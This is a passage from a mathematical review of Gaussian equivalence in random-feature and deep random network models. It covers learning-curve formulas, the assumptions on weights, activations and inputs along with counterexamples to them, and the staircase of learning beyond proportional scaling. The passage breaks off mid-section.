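and let $at - cu$ be the best linear fit to $f$. This treats the derivative of the loss in the same way as the linear coefficient $\kappa_1$ treats an activation function. With $\varphi = \Phi^\top\theta_\star/\sqrt{k^\star}$ as before, the fitted readout has the same $q$ and $m$ as

$$\frac{\hat\theta}{\sqrt k} \approx (\Omega+\mu I)^{-1}\left(\frac ac\,\varphi + \frac{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f^2]}}{c\sqrt n}\,\Omega^{1/2}g\right), \qquad \mu = \frac{\lambda k}{nc},$$

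where $g$ is a standard Gaussian vector. The first term is the average fit and the second is the variation between training sets. Computing $q$ and $m$ from this expression gives two equations, and a third is

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{nc}\operatorname{tr}\!\big[\Omega(\Omega+\mu I)^{-1}\big].$$

The numbers $a$, $c$ and $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ are low-dimensional integrals that depend on $q$, $m$ and $\gamma$, so we can compute them by fixed-point iteration. For squared loss and labels equal to signal plus noise, $a = c = 1/(1+\gamma)$, and we recover the ridge formula.

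If the label is the sign of the target's signal, the misclassification rate is

$$\frac1\pi\arccos\frac{m}{\sqrt{\rho q}} .$$

As an example, apply ridge regression directly to isotropic Gaussian inputs, where the label is the sign of a linear function of the input. The linear part of such a label has variance $2/\pi$, the same as for the one-layer sign target in the earlier learning curve, so the best squared errors are again 0.696 at $n = d$ and 0.461 at $n = 4d$. From the expression for the readout, the squared correlation between score and signal is

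$$\frac{2/\pi}{2/\pi + E/\alpha},$$

with $E$ the squared error and $\alpha = n/d$. The correlation is 0.69 at $n = d$ and 0.92 at $n = 4d$, and the misclassification rate falls from 26% to 13%. The squared errors need only the covariances, but the last step also uses the joint Gaussian distribution of score and signal.

### Evidence and proofs for deep features

Schröder and colleagues tested the second conjecture with logistic regression at $d = 1000$. One target was the sign of a linear function of the input, and the other had a hidden layer of erf units before the sign. The learners had two random hidden layers, with either $\tanh(2x)$ activations and $\lambda = 0.05$ or erf activations and $\lambda = 0.1$. The misclassification rates, averaged over 20 runs, closely followed the predicted learning curves.

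These activation functions are smooth and odd, and the learners have two hidden layers, so the 2024 covariance theorem applies. The simulations therefore mainly test the other claim, that the covariances are enough to predict a classifier's error.

Bosch, Panahi and Hassibi (2023), in *Precise Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Random Feature Models*, proved part of the conjectured equivalence at any fixed depth. Like the fixed-input theorem of Schröder and colleagues, their result uses the randomness of the hidden weights and requires the same condition on the training inputs. Because each unit has its own weights, they can replace a layer by its noisy linear version one unit at a time, then do the same for the layer before it.

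The result covers the training error and smooth bounded functions of the fitted readout, with a difference of about $1/\sqrt n$ up to logarithmic factors. It requires odd activation functions and a smooth convex loss and penalty. The test error is harder to analyse because it depends on the readout and, through $\Omega$ and $\Phi$, on the hidden weights. Bosch and colleagues treat it only for squared loss, with labels that are a noisy linear function of the learner's own last-layer features.

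The theorem of Zhang and colleagues is another route. It requires the features and the label to satisfy a Poincaré inequality jointly. The features alone satisfy one at any fixed depth if the inputs are Gaussian, the activation functions are Lipschitz and the weight matrices have bounded norm. But the joint inequality fails when the label is the exact sign of the target's signal, as in the logistic simulations, because a smooth function of features and label can then equal 1 on one class and 0 on the other with almost no gradient. The theorem also requires the features to have a minimum variance in every direction. Even for noisy labels that meet these conditions, it does not establish that the informative part of the score and the target's signal are jointly Gaussian, which Gaussian equivalence requires for losses such as the logistic.

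## What the weights, activations and inputs must satisfy

The one-layer derivation relies on random weights making different units nearly uncorrelated and giving all units nearly the same variance. Unusual weights, activation functions or inputs can each break these properties. Some other conditions in the theorems only make the proofs easier, and the prediction holds without them.

### Units that resemble each other

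If two units have identical rows of weights, their activations are identical too, so their off-diagonal entry in $\Omega$ is the full variance $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]$. The linearised covariance gives only $\kappa_1^2 r$, because linearisation replaces the residuals of the two units with independent noise.

A single pair of identical units changes only two of the $k$ eigenvalues, which would not show in a learning curve. The effect is visible when a layer of $2d$ sign units forms $d$ identical pairs. Ridge regression gives both units in a pair the same weight, so the layer makes exactly the same predictions as one with $d$ different units and the same penalty. With isotropic inputs, it misses 52% of a target's linear part even with unlimited data. Applying the recursion to all $2d$ rows predicts 41%, because it treats the two units' noises as independent, and averaging independent noises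 would halve their variance. Adding $\kappa_*^2$ to each pair's off-diagonal entries in the linearised covariance corrects this by making the two units share their noise.

Rows that only partly overlap cause smaller errors. If two pre-activations have correlation $\rho$, the linearised entry omits the terms $c_2^2\rho^2 + c_3^2\rho^3 + \cdots$ of the Hermite series. At $\rho = 0.5$, these terms sum to 0.015 for the sign function, which is 4% of its $\kappa_*^2$. For ReLU, the degree-2 term alone is 0.020, or 22% of $\kappa_*^2$.

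Hu and Lu require every pair of rows, scaled to about unit length, to have an inner product of at most $(\log k)^2/\sqrt k$. Gaussian rows satisfy this with very high probability. However, the condition only describes the limit, because below about 5,500 units the bound is larger than 1 and excludes nothing. Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, instead require the sum of the fourth powers of the inner products over all pairs of rows to be much smaller than $\sqrt k$. For independent random rows this sum stays of order 1, and each identical pair adds 2, so the theorem still holds with a few duplicates.

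Small overlaps can also cause problems if they all have the same sign. Goldt and colleagues give an example in which the inner product of every pair of rows equals $c/\sqrt k$ for a constant $c$. These inner products are as small as those of random rows, but all units share a common component. With 1,000 units and overlaps of 0.03, the matrix of inner products has an eigenvalue of 31, whereas for random rows with $k = d$ the largest is about 4. In this case, the theorem of Goldt and colleagues guarantees a Gaussian score only if the readout has almost no component along the direction in which all weights are equal. The test-error theorem of Schröder and colleagues excludes this case by requiring weight matrices of bounded norm.

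The covariance theorem of Schröder and colleagues allows any weight rows with sufficiently light tails, Gaussian or not. Hu and Lu expect most of their proof to work for fixed weight matrices that meet their conditions.

### Rows of different lengths

The derivation uses one variance $r$ for all units, which requires rows of nearly equal length. If the lengths differ, each unit has its own variance $r_i$ and its own coefficients. For one layer the result is still simple. The off-diagonal entries become

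$$\Omega_{ij} \approx \kappa_1(r_i)\,\kappa_1(r_j)\,\frac{w_i^\top\Omega_0 w_j}{d},$$

and the diagonal gains $\kappa_*^2(r_i)$ instead of a common constant.

Suppose half the units of a tanh layer have $r_i = 1$ and the other half $r_i = 4$. Their slopes are 0.61 and 0.36, and their activation variances are 0.39 and 0.64. A single pair of coefficients, computed at the average variance of 2.5, would give activation variances of 0.27 and 0.85. This error does not shrink as the network grows.

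Guionnet and Piccolo (2025) report in *Global Law of Conjugate Kernel Random Matrices with Heavy-Tailed Weights* that Dabo and Male extended the spectral result to matrices whose entries have unequal variances and again found a linear model with added noise.

### Heavy-tailed weights

With heavy-tailed weights, a few entries dominate each row, so two units with a large weight on the same input coordinate remain strongly correlated however large the dimension. Guionnet and Piccolo study weights that follow a symmetric stable distribution with infinite variance, such as the Cauchy distribution, and sparse weights, where each row has a bounded number of nonzero entries on average.

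As an extreme example, suppose each row has a single nonzero weight, $\pm\sqrt d$, at a random position. Two units then have correlation $\pm1$ if they use the same coordinate, which has probability $1/d$, and zero otherwise. The average squared correlation is $1/d$, as for Gaussian weights, but here it comes from the few pairs that share a coordinate. For those pairs, the higher-degree terms are as large as the linear one. At $k = d$, a unit shares its coordinate with one other unit on average.

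Guionnet and Piccolo proved that the eigenvalue distribution of the sample covariance still converges for smooth, bounded, odd activation functions, provided the inputs have light tails. The limit depends on the whole activation function and on the distributions of the weights and inputs, so $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_*$ no longer determine it. They give the limit's moments but no simple substitute model, and they do not treat the test error. Kanazawa cites the result as a case that behaves differently from the usual equivalence.

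### Activation functions with a nonzero mean

The expansion for two units starts with the term $(\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)])^2$, which is zero only if the activation function has mean zero. Plain ReLU has a mean of 0.399 at $r = 1$, so this term adds 0.159 to every entry of $\Omega$. With 1,000 units, this adds an eigenvalue of about 159, while for $k = d$ the others are at most about 1.1.

In the last hidden layer, the extra term is nearly harmless. A readout that gives every unit the same small weight adds a constant $b$ to the prediction. The penalty is about $6.3\,\lambda b^2$ at any width, which is negligible compared with a sum of $n$ squared errors, so the fit has an almost unpenalised intercept. Hu and Lu, and Kanazawa, therefore add a constant to each feature of the linear substitute.

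A nonzero mean in an earlier layer changes the coefficients. Suppose the first layer uses plain ReLU, with $r = 1$ and unit weight variance. Each unit in the second layer has a fixed offset equal to 0.399 times the sum of its weights divided by $\sqrt{k_1}$. The offsets have a standard deviation of 0.40 across units, and the pre-activations vary around them with a standard deviation of 0.58. If the second layer is also ReLU, a unit with an offset of $+0.40$ has a slope of 0.75, and one with an offset of $-0.40$ has a slope of 0.25. The recursion would give both units the same slope.

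We can either compute coefficients unit by unit or subtract the mean after every layer. For ReLU, this mean is $\sqrt{r_\ell/2\pi}$, which changes with the layer. Cui and colleagues assume odd activation functions for simplicity, but note that their formulas need only a zero mean at each layer.

Odd functions are convenient because they average zero for every unit, even if the rows differ in length. Hu and Lu use this in their central limit theorem. They remove from all other units the part of the pre-activation shared with unit $i$, which makes unit $i$ independent of the rest, and its zero mean then removes the leading term. They describe oddness as a limitation of their results. Demir and Doğan (2024), in *Input-Label Correlation Governs a Linear-to-Nonlinear Transition...*, suspect that it is an artefact of the proof, since ReLU and softplus, which are not odd, followed their theory in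 every experiment.

Oddness still matters somewhat, because an activation function with a degree-2 part needs stricter conditions, as Goldt and colleagues show. With such a function and equal readout weights, the score depends on the length of the input and need not be Gaussian. Giving the readout weights random signs avoids this problem.

### Jumps and fast growth

The coefficients $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_*$ are averages of $\sigma$, so they exist even when $\sigma$ has no derivative. The theorems still assume bounded slope so that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the features. The sign function violates this condition. If we rotate the input by a small angle $\phi$, a fraction $\phi/\pi$ of the units flip. The input moves a distance of $\phi\sqrt d$ and the features move $2\sqrt{k\phi/\pi}$, so the ratio of feature movement to input movement grows without limit as $\phi$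 shrinks.

The prediction still works for sign networks, both in the simulations described earlier and in an experiment by Goldt and colleagues. They generated inputs by passing 800 Gaussian variables through a random sign layer with 8,000 units, then trained a small two-layer network on these inputs, using each sample once. The error they predicted from a Gaussian model matched the error of a single training run throughout.

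For one hidden layer, the slope also need not be bounded in theory. The ridge regression theorem of Demir and Doğan assumes only that the activation function is odd and grows no faster than a polynomial, so it covers the sign function. Some limit on growth is essential, because for $\sigma(z) = e^{z^2/4}$ at $r = 1$ the activations have infinite variance and $\kappa_*$ does not exist.

### Even activation functions

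An even activation function, such as $z^2 - 1$ or $|z|$ minus its mean, has $\kappa_1 = 0$. The theorems still hold, but the features are useless for any linear target because the inputs $x$ and $-x$ produce the same features and opposite labels. If the inputs are symmetric about zero, every feature is therefore uncorrelated with the label, and more data cannot help.

Even features carry information about quadratic functions of the input. With isotropic inputs and a number of samples only proportional to the input dimension, a readout can extract little of this beyond the input's length, so the linearised prediction is still a good guide for targets with random weights. One even layer anywhere in the network removes the linear part, because the slopes of all layers multiply and an even layer's slope is zero. Adding a bias restores it. For example, $(z+b)^2$ has a slope of $2b$.

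### Inputs that are not Gaussian

Inputs with independent, light-tailed coordinates also give nearly Gaussian pre-activations in the first layer, since each pre-activation is a sum of many small terms. To derive the test error from the covariances, Schröder and colleagues require only that the features concentrate. Yaakoubi and colleagues point out that such conditions cover data formed by applying a Lipschitz function to Gaussian variables, including the images many generators produce. Using measured covariances, Goldt and colleagues found that predictions closely matched simulations for images from pre-trained generators.

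The recursion can fail badly for inputs that do not concentrate. Suppose each input has a single nonzero coordinate, equal to $\pm\sqrt d$ and at a random position, so that the input covariance is the identity. The inputs pass through a random sign layer with $2d$ units. There are only $d$ different inputs up to sign, so the features span at most $d$ dimensions and at least half the eigenvalues of $\Omega$ are zero, whereas the eigenvalues of the linearised covariance are all at least 0.363.

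Inputs that vary in overall scale cause a different problem. Let half the inputs have covariance $I/4$ and the other half $9I/4$. The average ReLU activation is 0.20 in the first group and 0.60 in the second, so no single constant centres both. After we subtract the overall mean of 0.40, every feature averages −0.20 in the first group and +0.20 in the second. With 1,000 units, this shared shift adds an eigenvalue of about 40 to the activation covariance. Sign activations are unaffected because they don't depend on the input's scale.

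### A strong input direction that predicts the label

The derivation also assumes that no single direction accounts for much of the input's variation. Demir and Doğan study what happens when one direction does stand out and also predicts the label. The inputs have covariance

$$\Omega_0 = I + \theta\,\gamma\gamma^\top,$$

where $\gamma$ is a unit vector, called the spike, and $\theta$ is its strength. The label is a nonlinear function of the input along another unit vector, $v$. The alignment $a = \gamma^\top v$ is 1 if the label depends only on the spike direction.

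For odd activation functions and $\theta$ growing more slowly than $\sqrt d$, they prove that the usual linearisation of $\Omega$ remains accurate. The problem is the covariance between the features and the label. Let $\eta_i$ be the correlation between unit $i$'s pre-activation and the input's component along $v$. If $c_n$ and $c_n^\star$ are the Hermite coefficients of the activation function and the label function,

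$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u_i)\,y] \approx c_1c_1^\star\,\eta_i + c_2c_2^\star\,\eta_i^2 + c_3c_3^\star\,\eta_i^3 + \cdots,$$

apart from a constant term, which vanishes for activation functions with mean zero.

The linear theory keeps only the first term. Without a spike, $\eta_i$ is about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.05 for $d = 400$, and the other terms are negligible. With a fully aligned spike of strength $\sqrt d = 20$, a typical $\eta_i$ is 0.22, so the quadratic terms are about 20 times as large as without the spike.

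A higher-degree Hermite term matters only if the activation function and the label function both contain that degree. In simulations with $\theta = \sqrt d$ and $a = 1$, the linear theory was accurate when one of these functions was tanh and the other was ReLU, but not when both were tanh or both were ReLU. Tanh has no degree-2 part and ReLU has no degree-3 part, so the mixed pairs share neither degree. Replacing the activation function with the first few terms of its Hermite series plus noise gave accurate predictions in all four cases.

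The linear theory worked for every activation function tested when $\gamma$ and $v$ were nearly orthogonal, even at $\theta = \sqrt d$. A strong spike alone therefore does not make the theory fail.

Demir and Doğan interpret their result as a phase transition and prove that the linear theory holds if all the $\eta_i$ are of order $1/\sqrt d$. This condition is stricter than necessary. The quadratic terms matter only if the sum of their squares over the $k$ units does not vanish. For an aligned spike of strength $\theta = d^\beta$, this sum is of order $d^{2\beta-1}$, which tends to zero for $\beta < 1/2$, the whole range their theorems cover. In the limit, the quadratic term should therefore begin to matter only at $\beta = 1/2$. In their simulations at $d = 400$, nonlinear features began to outperform linear ones at about $\beta = 0.4$, which is plausible for a network of this size.

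That observation comes from comparing two artificial activation functions, one linear and one cubic, with coefficients tuned to minimise the test error. At $\theta = \sqrt d$, the two performed equally well for alignments up to 0.3, and the cubic one was clearly better above 0.6. At intermediate sample sizes, the error of ordinary ReLU features peaked, and they did worse than the tuned linear features.

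Demir and Doğan also classified CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars, using 4,000 training images and 3,072 random features. They varied the correlation between inputs and labels by mixing true labels with random ones. The gap between the actual error and the linear prediction grew with the correlation, while the polynomial model followed the actual error throughout.

One proposal for stronger spikes is to treat the input's component along the spike separately. If we hold this component fixed, the remaining variation has no dominant direction, and Gaussian equivalence can apply to it.

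### Inputs in clusters

A single Gaussian does not describe images of different objects well, because they form clusters. In *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) use the replica method to derive error formulas for linear models on Gaussian mixtures, in which each cluster has its own mean and covariance. A single Gaussian gives the same errors if all clusters have the same covariance, the target's weight vector is uncorrelated with the cluster means, and the loss and label rule are symmetric under a change of sign.

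Correlation between the target and the cluster means changes the test error. For example, the inputs might come from two equally likely clusters with means $\pm m$ and identity covariance, where $m$ has length 1. The target is linear and noiseless, with a weight vector that points along $m$ and is scaled so that the signal has variance 1 within each cluster. For ridge regression with $n = 1.2d$ and $\lambda = 0.7$, the formula of Pesce and colleagues gives a test error of 0.28. Gaussian inputs with identity covariance would give 0.32. Pesce and colleagues conclude that even a small correlation breaks Gaussian universality.

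For ridge regression, however, the difference comes entirely from the choice of Gaussian. The covariance of the whole mixture is $I + mm^\top$, not $I$. Putting this matrix into the ridge formula gives their expression exactly, including the value of 0.28, so the covariance-based prediction still holds for inputs clustered this way. It may fail with logistic loss, because the two-humped distribution of the inputs along $m$ carries over to the score.

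Clusters with different covariances are a more serious problem, as the example with two input scales shows. Pesce and colleagues tested real images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with labels from a random linear function of the features. When the images were passed through a random feature map with erf, tanh or sign activation, both training and test errors matched the Gaussian prediction. For raw CIFAR-10 images, or after other fixed transformations, only the training error matched.

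The matching training errors are weak evidence for Gaussian behaviour. When least squares without a penalty fits a noisy linear target using $k$ features and $n > k$ samples, it leaves a fraction $1 - k/n$ of the noise variance in the training residuals. This holds for any features, Gaussian or not, that are linearly independent on the training set.

*Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (2023) replaces the data with a Gaussian mixture where a single Gaussian fails. It shows that the mixture is equivalent to the original data in several settings, including random features and images from generators.

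### Depth compared with width

The theory keeps the number of layers fixed while the widths go to infinity. Otherwise the approximation errors of many layers could accumulate, and the activations could concentrate along a few directions. We can measure the second effect by the effective number of directions,

$$\frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Omega_L)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Omega_L^2)},$$

which is $k$ if all eigenvalues are equal and close to 1 if one dominates.

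For a deep linear network with isotropic inputs and width $k$ in every layer, this number is about $k/(L+1)$ as long as $L$ is much smaller than $k$. At width 1,000, it is about 91 after ten layers and about 10 after a hundred. If the depth grows in proportion to the width, the number of remaining directions stays bounded as the network widens, which violates the recursion's condition that $\operatorname{tr}(\Omega_\ell^2)/k_\ell$ stays finite. The length of the feature vector also varies substantially between inputs, and the spectrum differs from one draw of the weights to the next, so there is no single learning curve to predict.

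A tanh network with unit weight variance stays mostly linear, so it should lose directions much as a linear network does. In a sign network, the noise from each layer keeps the activations spread out, but after ten layers only about 1% of their variance is still linear in the input. A readout then has almost nothing to learn from, even when the depth is still far below the width.

The direct checks of the recursion are far from this regime. In the deepest check by Cui and colleagues, the ratio of depth to width was only 0.014.

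### The assumptions side by side

| Assumption | Role in the theory | Example that breaks it | Known repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly orthogonal rows | Keeps different units almost uncorrelated | Units in identical pairs | Let similar units share their noise |
| Rows of equal length | Gives all units the same coefficients | Tanh units with variances 1 and 4 | Coefficients for each unit |
| Light-tailed weights | Prevents a few weights from dominating | One nonzero weight per row | Moments of the spectrum only; no general formula for the test error |
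| Activations with mean zero | Removes a large rank-one term | Plain ReLU in an early layer | Subtract the mean at every layer |
| Bounded slope | Used to prove concentration | Sign function, for which the prediction still works | Weaker growth condition for one layer |
| Nonzero linear coefficient | Lets the linear signal through | $z^2-1$ | Add a bias |
| Concentrated inputs | Makes pre-activations Gaussian with a common scale | Inputs with one nonzero coordinate, or with two scales | Gaussian mixture for clustered inputs |
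| No strong direction aligned with the label | Makes higher-degree terms of $\Phi$ negligible | Aligned spike of strength $\sqrt d$ with ReLU features and a ReLU label function | Polynomial model with noise, or a measured $\Phi$ |
| Fixed depth | Limits accumulated error and keeps many directions active | Linear network as deep as it is wide | No general replacement for the recursion |

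## When samples grow faster than the input dimension

The linearised prediction treats the nonlinear part of the target as noise, which works only while there are far fewer samples than nonlinear functions of the input. With more samples and more features, the network can learn some of that nonlinear part.

### Counting directions

A linear function of $d$ inputs has $d$ coefficients. A quadratic function has another $d(d+1)/2$, one for each square and each product of two inputs. In general, the number of independent polynomials of degree $j$ is

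$$\binom{d+j-1}{j} \approx \frac{d^j}{j!}.$$

At $d = 1000$ there are 1,000 linear directions, 500,500 quadratic ones and about 167 million cubic ones.

A very wide random layer, or the corresponding kernel, treats all quadratic functions of isotropic inputs alike. When $n$ is below $d^2/2$, a readout trained on $n$ samples can learn at most about $2n/d^2$ of the target's quadratic part. With 4,000 samples at $d = 1000$, this is 0.8%. As $d$ grows, the fraction tends to zero if $n$ is proportional to $d$ and stays fixed if $n$ is proportional to $d^2$.

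The learner also needs enough features. A layer of $k$ units spans at most $k$ dimensions, so it can represent a fixed fraction of the quadratic functions only if $k$ is also of order $d^2$. The networks considered so far have widths proportional to $d$, so even their best possible readout misses almost all of a random target's quadratic part. More samples only bring the trained readout closer to that best one.

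### One coefficient for each learnable degree

For one hidden layer with isotropic inputs, weight rows of equal length and $r = 1$, the covariance of two units is the power series $c_1^2\rho_{ij} + c_2^2\rho_{ij}^2 + \cdots$ in their correlation, where $c_j$ is the activation function's Hermite coefficient of degree $j$. Let $R$ be the matrix of correlations and $R^{\circ 2}$ the matrix of their squares. In the proportional regime, only the first term keeps its off-diagonal entries. With $k$ of order $d^2$, the second does too:

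$$\Omega \approx c_1^2 R + c_2^2 R^{\circ 2} + \big(c_3^2 + c_4^2 + \cdots\big) I .$$

The linear coefficient $\kappa_1 = c_1$ is unchanged, but $\kappa_*^2$ splits into a quadratic coefficient $c_2^2$ and a smaller noise term. For ReLU, $\kappa_*^2 = 0.091$ splits into a quadratic signal of 0.080 and noise of 0.011. If $n$ and $k$ are both of order $d^j$, there is one coefficient for each degree up to $j$, and higher degrees act as noise.

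With 2,500 ReLU units at $d = 50$ and the mean subtracted, the features have 50 directions with a variance of about 12.5, which carry the linear part. About 1,275 more directions carry the quadratic part. One of these has an isolated eigenvalue of about 4, and the variances of the rest average 0.16. The remaining directions contain only noise, with a variance of 0.011.

The approximation needs a small correction because, as Wen and colleagues note, the degree-3 matrix is close to the identity plus $3R/d$. The large eigenvalues of $R$ are about $k/d$, so the extra term changes $d$ eigenvalues of $\Omega$ by an amount of order 1. Absorbing it into the linear term changes that term's coefficient by only $3c_3^2/d$.

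For ridge regression, Gaussian equivalence still holds at these larger scales if the covariances include the additional terms. Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024) proved this in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* for a single random layer, with $n$ and $k$ proportional to possibly different powers of $d$. The 2024 theorem of Schröder and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because the largest eigenvalue of $\Omega$ grows like $k/d$ instead of staying bounded.

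Another approach does not require $n$ to scale as a power of $d$. *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz, 2024) approximates the test error of random feature ridge regression by a closed-form expression in the eigenvalues of the feature map. The guarantee is non-asymptotic and requires the features to satisfy a concentration condition.

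### The staircase

When the sample size $n$ lies well between $d^j$ and $d^{j+1}$, where $d$ is the input dimension, a sufficiently wide random layer learns the target's components up to degree $j$ and almost nothing of the higher-degree ones. The learning curve therefore drops in steps around sample sizes of order $d$, $d^2$, $d^3$ and so on, and is flat between them.

The height of each step is the variance of the target at that degree. For random targets with one hidden layer, unit weight variances and no label noise, the flat stretches are at the following test errors, provided that the learner's own activation function contains every degree involved:

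| Number of samples | ReLU target, mean subtracted | Sign target |
|---|---|---|
| Far below $d$ | 0.341 | 1 |
| Between $d$ and $d^2$ | 0.091 | 0.363 |
| Between $d^2$ and $d^3$ | 0.011 | 0.363 |
| Between $d^3$ and $d^4$ | 0.011 | 0.257 |

The ReLU curve has no step at $d^3$ because ReLU has no degree-3 part. The curve for an odd target such as sign has no step at $d^2$, so the linear description remains accurate for a kernel learning that target until $n$ is of order $d^3$.

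We can compute the shape of the quadratic step with the learning curve derived earlier for ridge regression on raw inputs. When $n$ is of order $d^2$, the linear part is already learned and uses up a negligible share of the samples. The $d^2/2$ quadratic directions now take the place of the $d$ linear ones, so $\alpha$ becomes $2n/d^2$. The signal variance $S$ is the quadratic part, 0.080 for ReLU, and the residual $N$ is 0.011. The excess error again solves

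$$e^2 + \big(N + (\alpha-1)S\big)e - SN = 0 .$$

The test error $N + e$ is 0.036 at $n = d^2/2$, 0.020 at $n = d^2$ and 0.015 at $n = 2d^2$. As in the proportional regime, a ReLU kernel needs no explicit penalty to reach these values.

### An early simulation

In 2023, Cui and colleagues tested this regime at $d = 30$. The target had one hidden layer of 20 units, with ReLU activation in one experiment and $\operatorname{erf}(2x)$ in the other, and its labels had no noise. They trained all layers of a network with 30 hidden units for 2,000 epochs using the Adam optimiser, and compared it with optimally tuned ridge regression and kernel regression.

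With on the order of $d^2$ samples, the trained network learned the target almost perfectly, with a squared error of about $10^{-5}$. Kernel regression's error was about a thousand times higher, and ridge regression's was higher still. For the ReLU target, the kernel's error agrees with the staircase, where it levels off at 0.011.

Cui and colleagues had expected the trained network to succeed, because on the order of $d^2$ samples should be necessary and sufficient to determine the target's weights. In the simulation, the target has 620 weights, fewer than $d^2 = 900$.

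A simulation at one small dimension can't confirm how the required sample size grows with $d$. At $d = 30$ there are 465 quadratic and 4,960 cubic directions, so the steps of the staircase are not far apart. The simulation does show that ridge regression is optimal in the proportional regime because there are too few samples, and that this optimality does not carry over to larger training sets.

### Two targets with the same covariances

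For other losses, knowing the covariances may not be enough at quadratic scaling. Wen and colleagues demonstrate this with two targets for which the Gaussian model makes identical predictions. The first depends on the input only through its component along a unit vector $u$:

$$y = 1 + 2H_2(u^\top x) + H_3(u^\top x).$$

The second replaces $H_2(u^\top x)$ with a random combination of all the quadratic Hermite polynomials of the input, and $H_3(u^\top x)$ with a random combination of all the cubic ones. Each combination has variance 1.

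The experiments used $d = 50$, ReLU features, $n = d^2/2 = 1{,}250$ samples and $\lambda = 0.001$. The training loss was either squared or hinge, and the test loss was either squared or zero-one. For the random polynomial, the Gaussian prediction was correct in all four combinations. For the target with a single direction, it was correct only when both losses were squared.

The distribution of the fitted scores shows why. A second experiment used squared training loss, 2,500 samples and 1,250 features with activation $x^2$. The scores on test inputs were approximately Gaussian for the random polynomial but clearly non-Gaussian for the target with a single direction.

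### The chi-squared term

Wen and colleagues explain this with a simpler learner that uses all the degree-2 Hermite polynomials of the input as its features. This is roughly what a random layer with activation $H_2$ becomes at infinite width. We can write the readout as a symmetric $d \times d$ matrix $B$, which gives the prediction

$$\frac{x^\top B x - \operatorname{tr}(B)}{\sqrt2} = \sum_{i=1}^d b_i\,\frac{z_i^2 - 1}{\sqrt2},$$

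where the $b_i$ are the eigenvalues of $B$ and the $z_i$ are the components of $x$ along its eigenvectors. The prediction is thus a weighted sum of independent, centred chi-squared variables, and a central limit theorem applies only if no single eigenvalue dominates. If the squared eigenvalues sum to 1, the fourth cumulant is $12\sum_i b_i^4$.

Let the target be a quadratic function of this kind with matrix $B_\star$. Ridge regression recovers a fraction $a$ of $B_\star$ and adds an error spread over so many directions that all the error's eigenvalues tend to zero. The error's contribution to the score is therefore Gaussian, so the shape of the score's distribution depends on $B_\star$.

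For a random polynomial, $B_\star$ is a random matrix with all eigenvalues of order $1/\sqrt d$. The fourth cumulant of the target is about $24/d$, or 0.48 at $d = 50$, and tends to zero as $d$ grows. For $y = H_2(u^\top x)$, the matrix is $uu^\top$, with one eigenvalue equal to 1 and the rest zero. The cumulant is then 12 in any dimension, and the score is approximately

$$a\,\frac{G_1^2 - 1}{\sqrt2} + \delta\, G_2 ,$$

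where $G_1 = u^\top x$ and $G_2$ are independent standard Gaussian variables and $\delta$ is the size of the error.

Suppose, for example, that $a = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.4$. The squared error is $0.2^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.20$, whether the signal is chi-squared or Gaussian. But if we use the sign of the score to predict the sign of the label, the prediction is wrong for 17% of inputs, while the Gaussian model gives 15%. The Gaussian model also makes half of the labels positive, although $H_2(u^\top x)$ is positive only when $|u^\top x| > 1$, which has a probability of 32%. A non-quadratic training loss also changes the fitted readout, and therefore even the squared test error.

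The same target causes no such problem in the proportional regime, because a readout there cannot fit $H_2(u^\top x)$. If the weight rows $w_j$ have length 1, this function enters feature $j$ with coefficient $c_2 (w_j^\top u)^2$, and the sum of $(w_j^\top u)^4$ over all $k$ features is about $3k/d^2$. This sum is about 3 for $k = d^2$, but 0.003 for $k = d = 1000$.

### When the Gaussian model still works

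Whether the Gaussian equivalence holds also depends on which variable we treat as the signal. Suppose, in the proportional regime, that the label is a function of $H_2(u^\top x)$. The equivalence holds if we take the signal to be $u^\top x$, which is already Gaussian, but replacing $H_2(u^\top x)$ with a Gaussian variable gives the wrong label distribution.

Wen and colleagues remove this ambiguity by writing the label as a function of finitely many nearly Gaussian variables, each a combination of Hermite polynomials of a single degree. Nualart and Peccati proved that such a variable, with mean zero and variance 1, is asymptotically Gaussian exactly when its fourth moment tends to 3. For degree 2, this means that all eigenvalues of its coefficient matrix tend to zero. The target $H_2(u^\top x)$ fails this test, so we have to express it through the degree-1 variable $u^\top x$.

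At quadratic scaling, the Gaussian model is accurate for all the losses considered if the label involves no degree-1 variable. If it involves one, the model is reliable in general only when the training and test losses are both quadratic. This problem can also arise for targets that depend on many directions, such as $u^\top x$ multiplied by a polynomial that involves all the inputs.

The quadratic part of the wide random networks used as targets earlier is spread over many directions and nearly Gaussian. But their linear part depends on a single direction of the input, so Gaussian equivalence is not guaranteed for them either when the loss is not quadratic.

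### The conditional Gaussian model

The repair is to keep the input's component along the target's direction as it is and replace only the rest with Gaussian variables. For a label that depends on $u^\top x$, the features become

$$h \approx c_0\mathbf 1 + c_1 r_1\,(u^\top x) + c_2 r_2\, H_2(u^\top x) + g ,$$

where $r_1$ has entries $w_j^\top u$ and $r_2$ has entries $(w_j^\top u)^2$. The vector $g$ is Gaussian and independent of $u^\top x$, with the covariance that the linear, quadratic and noise terms have without this direction. Compared with the ordinary Gaussian model, the only change is that one feature, $H_2(u^\top x)$, keeps its chi-squared distribution. If the label depends on $s$ directions, there are $s(s+1)/2$ such features, one for each square and each product.

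Wen and colleagues prove that the training errors of the random features model and this conditional model differ by an amount that shrinks like a small power of $1/d$. The label may also depend on higher-degree variables that are nearly Gaussian. Under further conditions, the test errors also agree in the limit.

The proof replaces one training sample at a time, as Hu and Lu did in the proportional regime, but in two rounds. The first round makes all Hermite terms of degree 3 and above Gaussian. The second does the same for the quadratic terms outside the target's directions. The second round requires that the fitted readout not create a dominant eigenvalue in any other direction, because this would produce another chi-squared term. To rule this out for all directions at once, Wen and colleagues compare the fit with one that has a given direction removed from both the inputs and the weights.

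The assumptions are narrower than the simulations:

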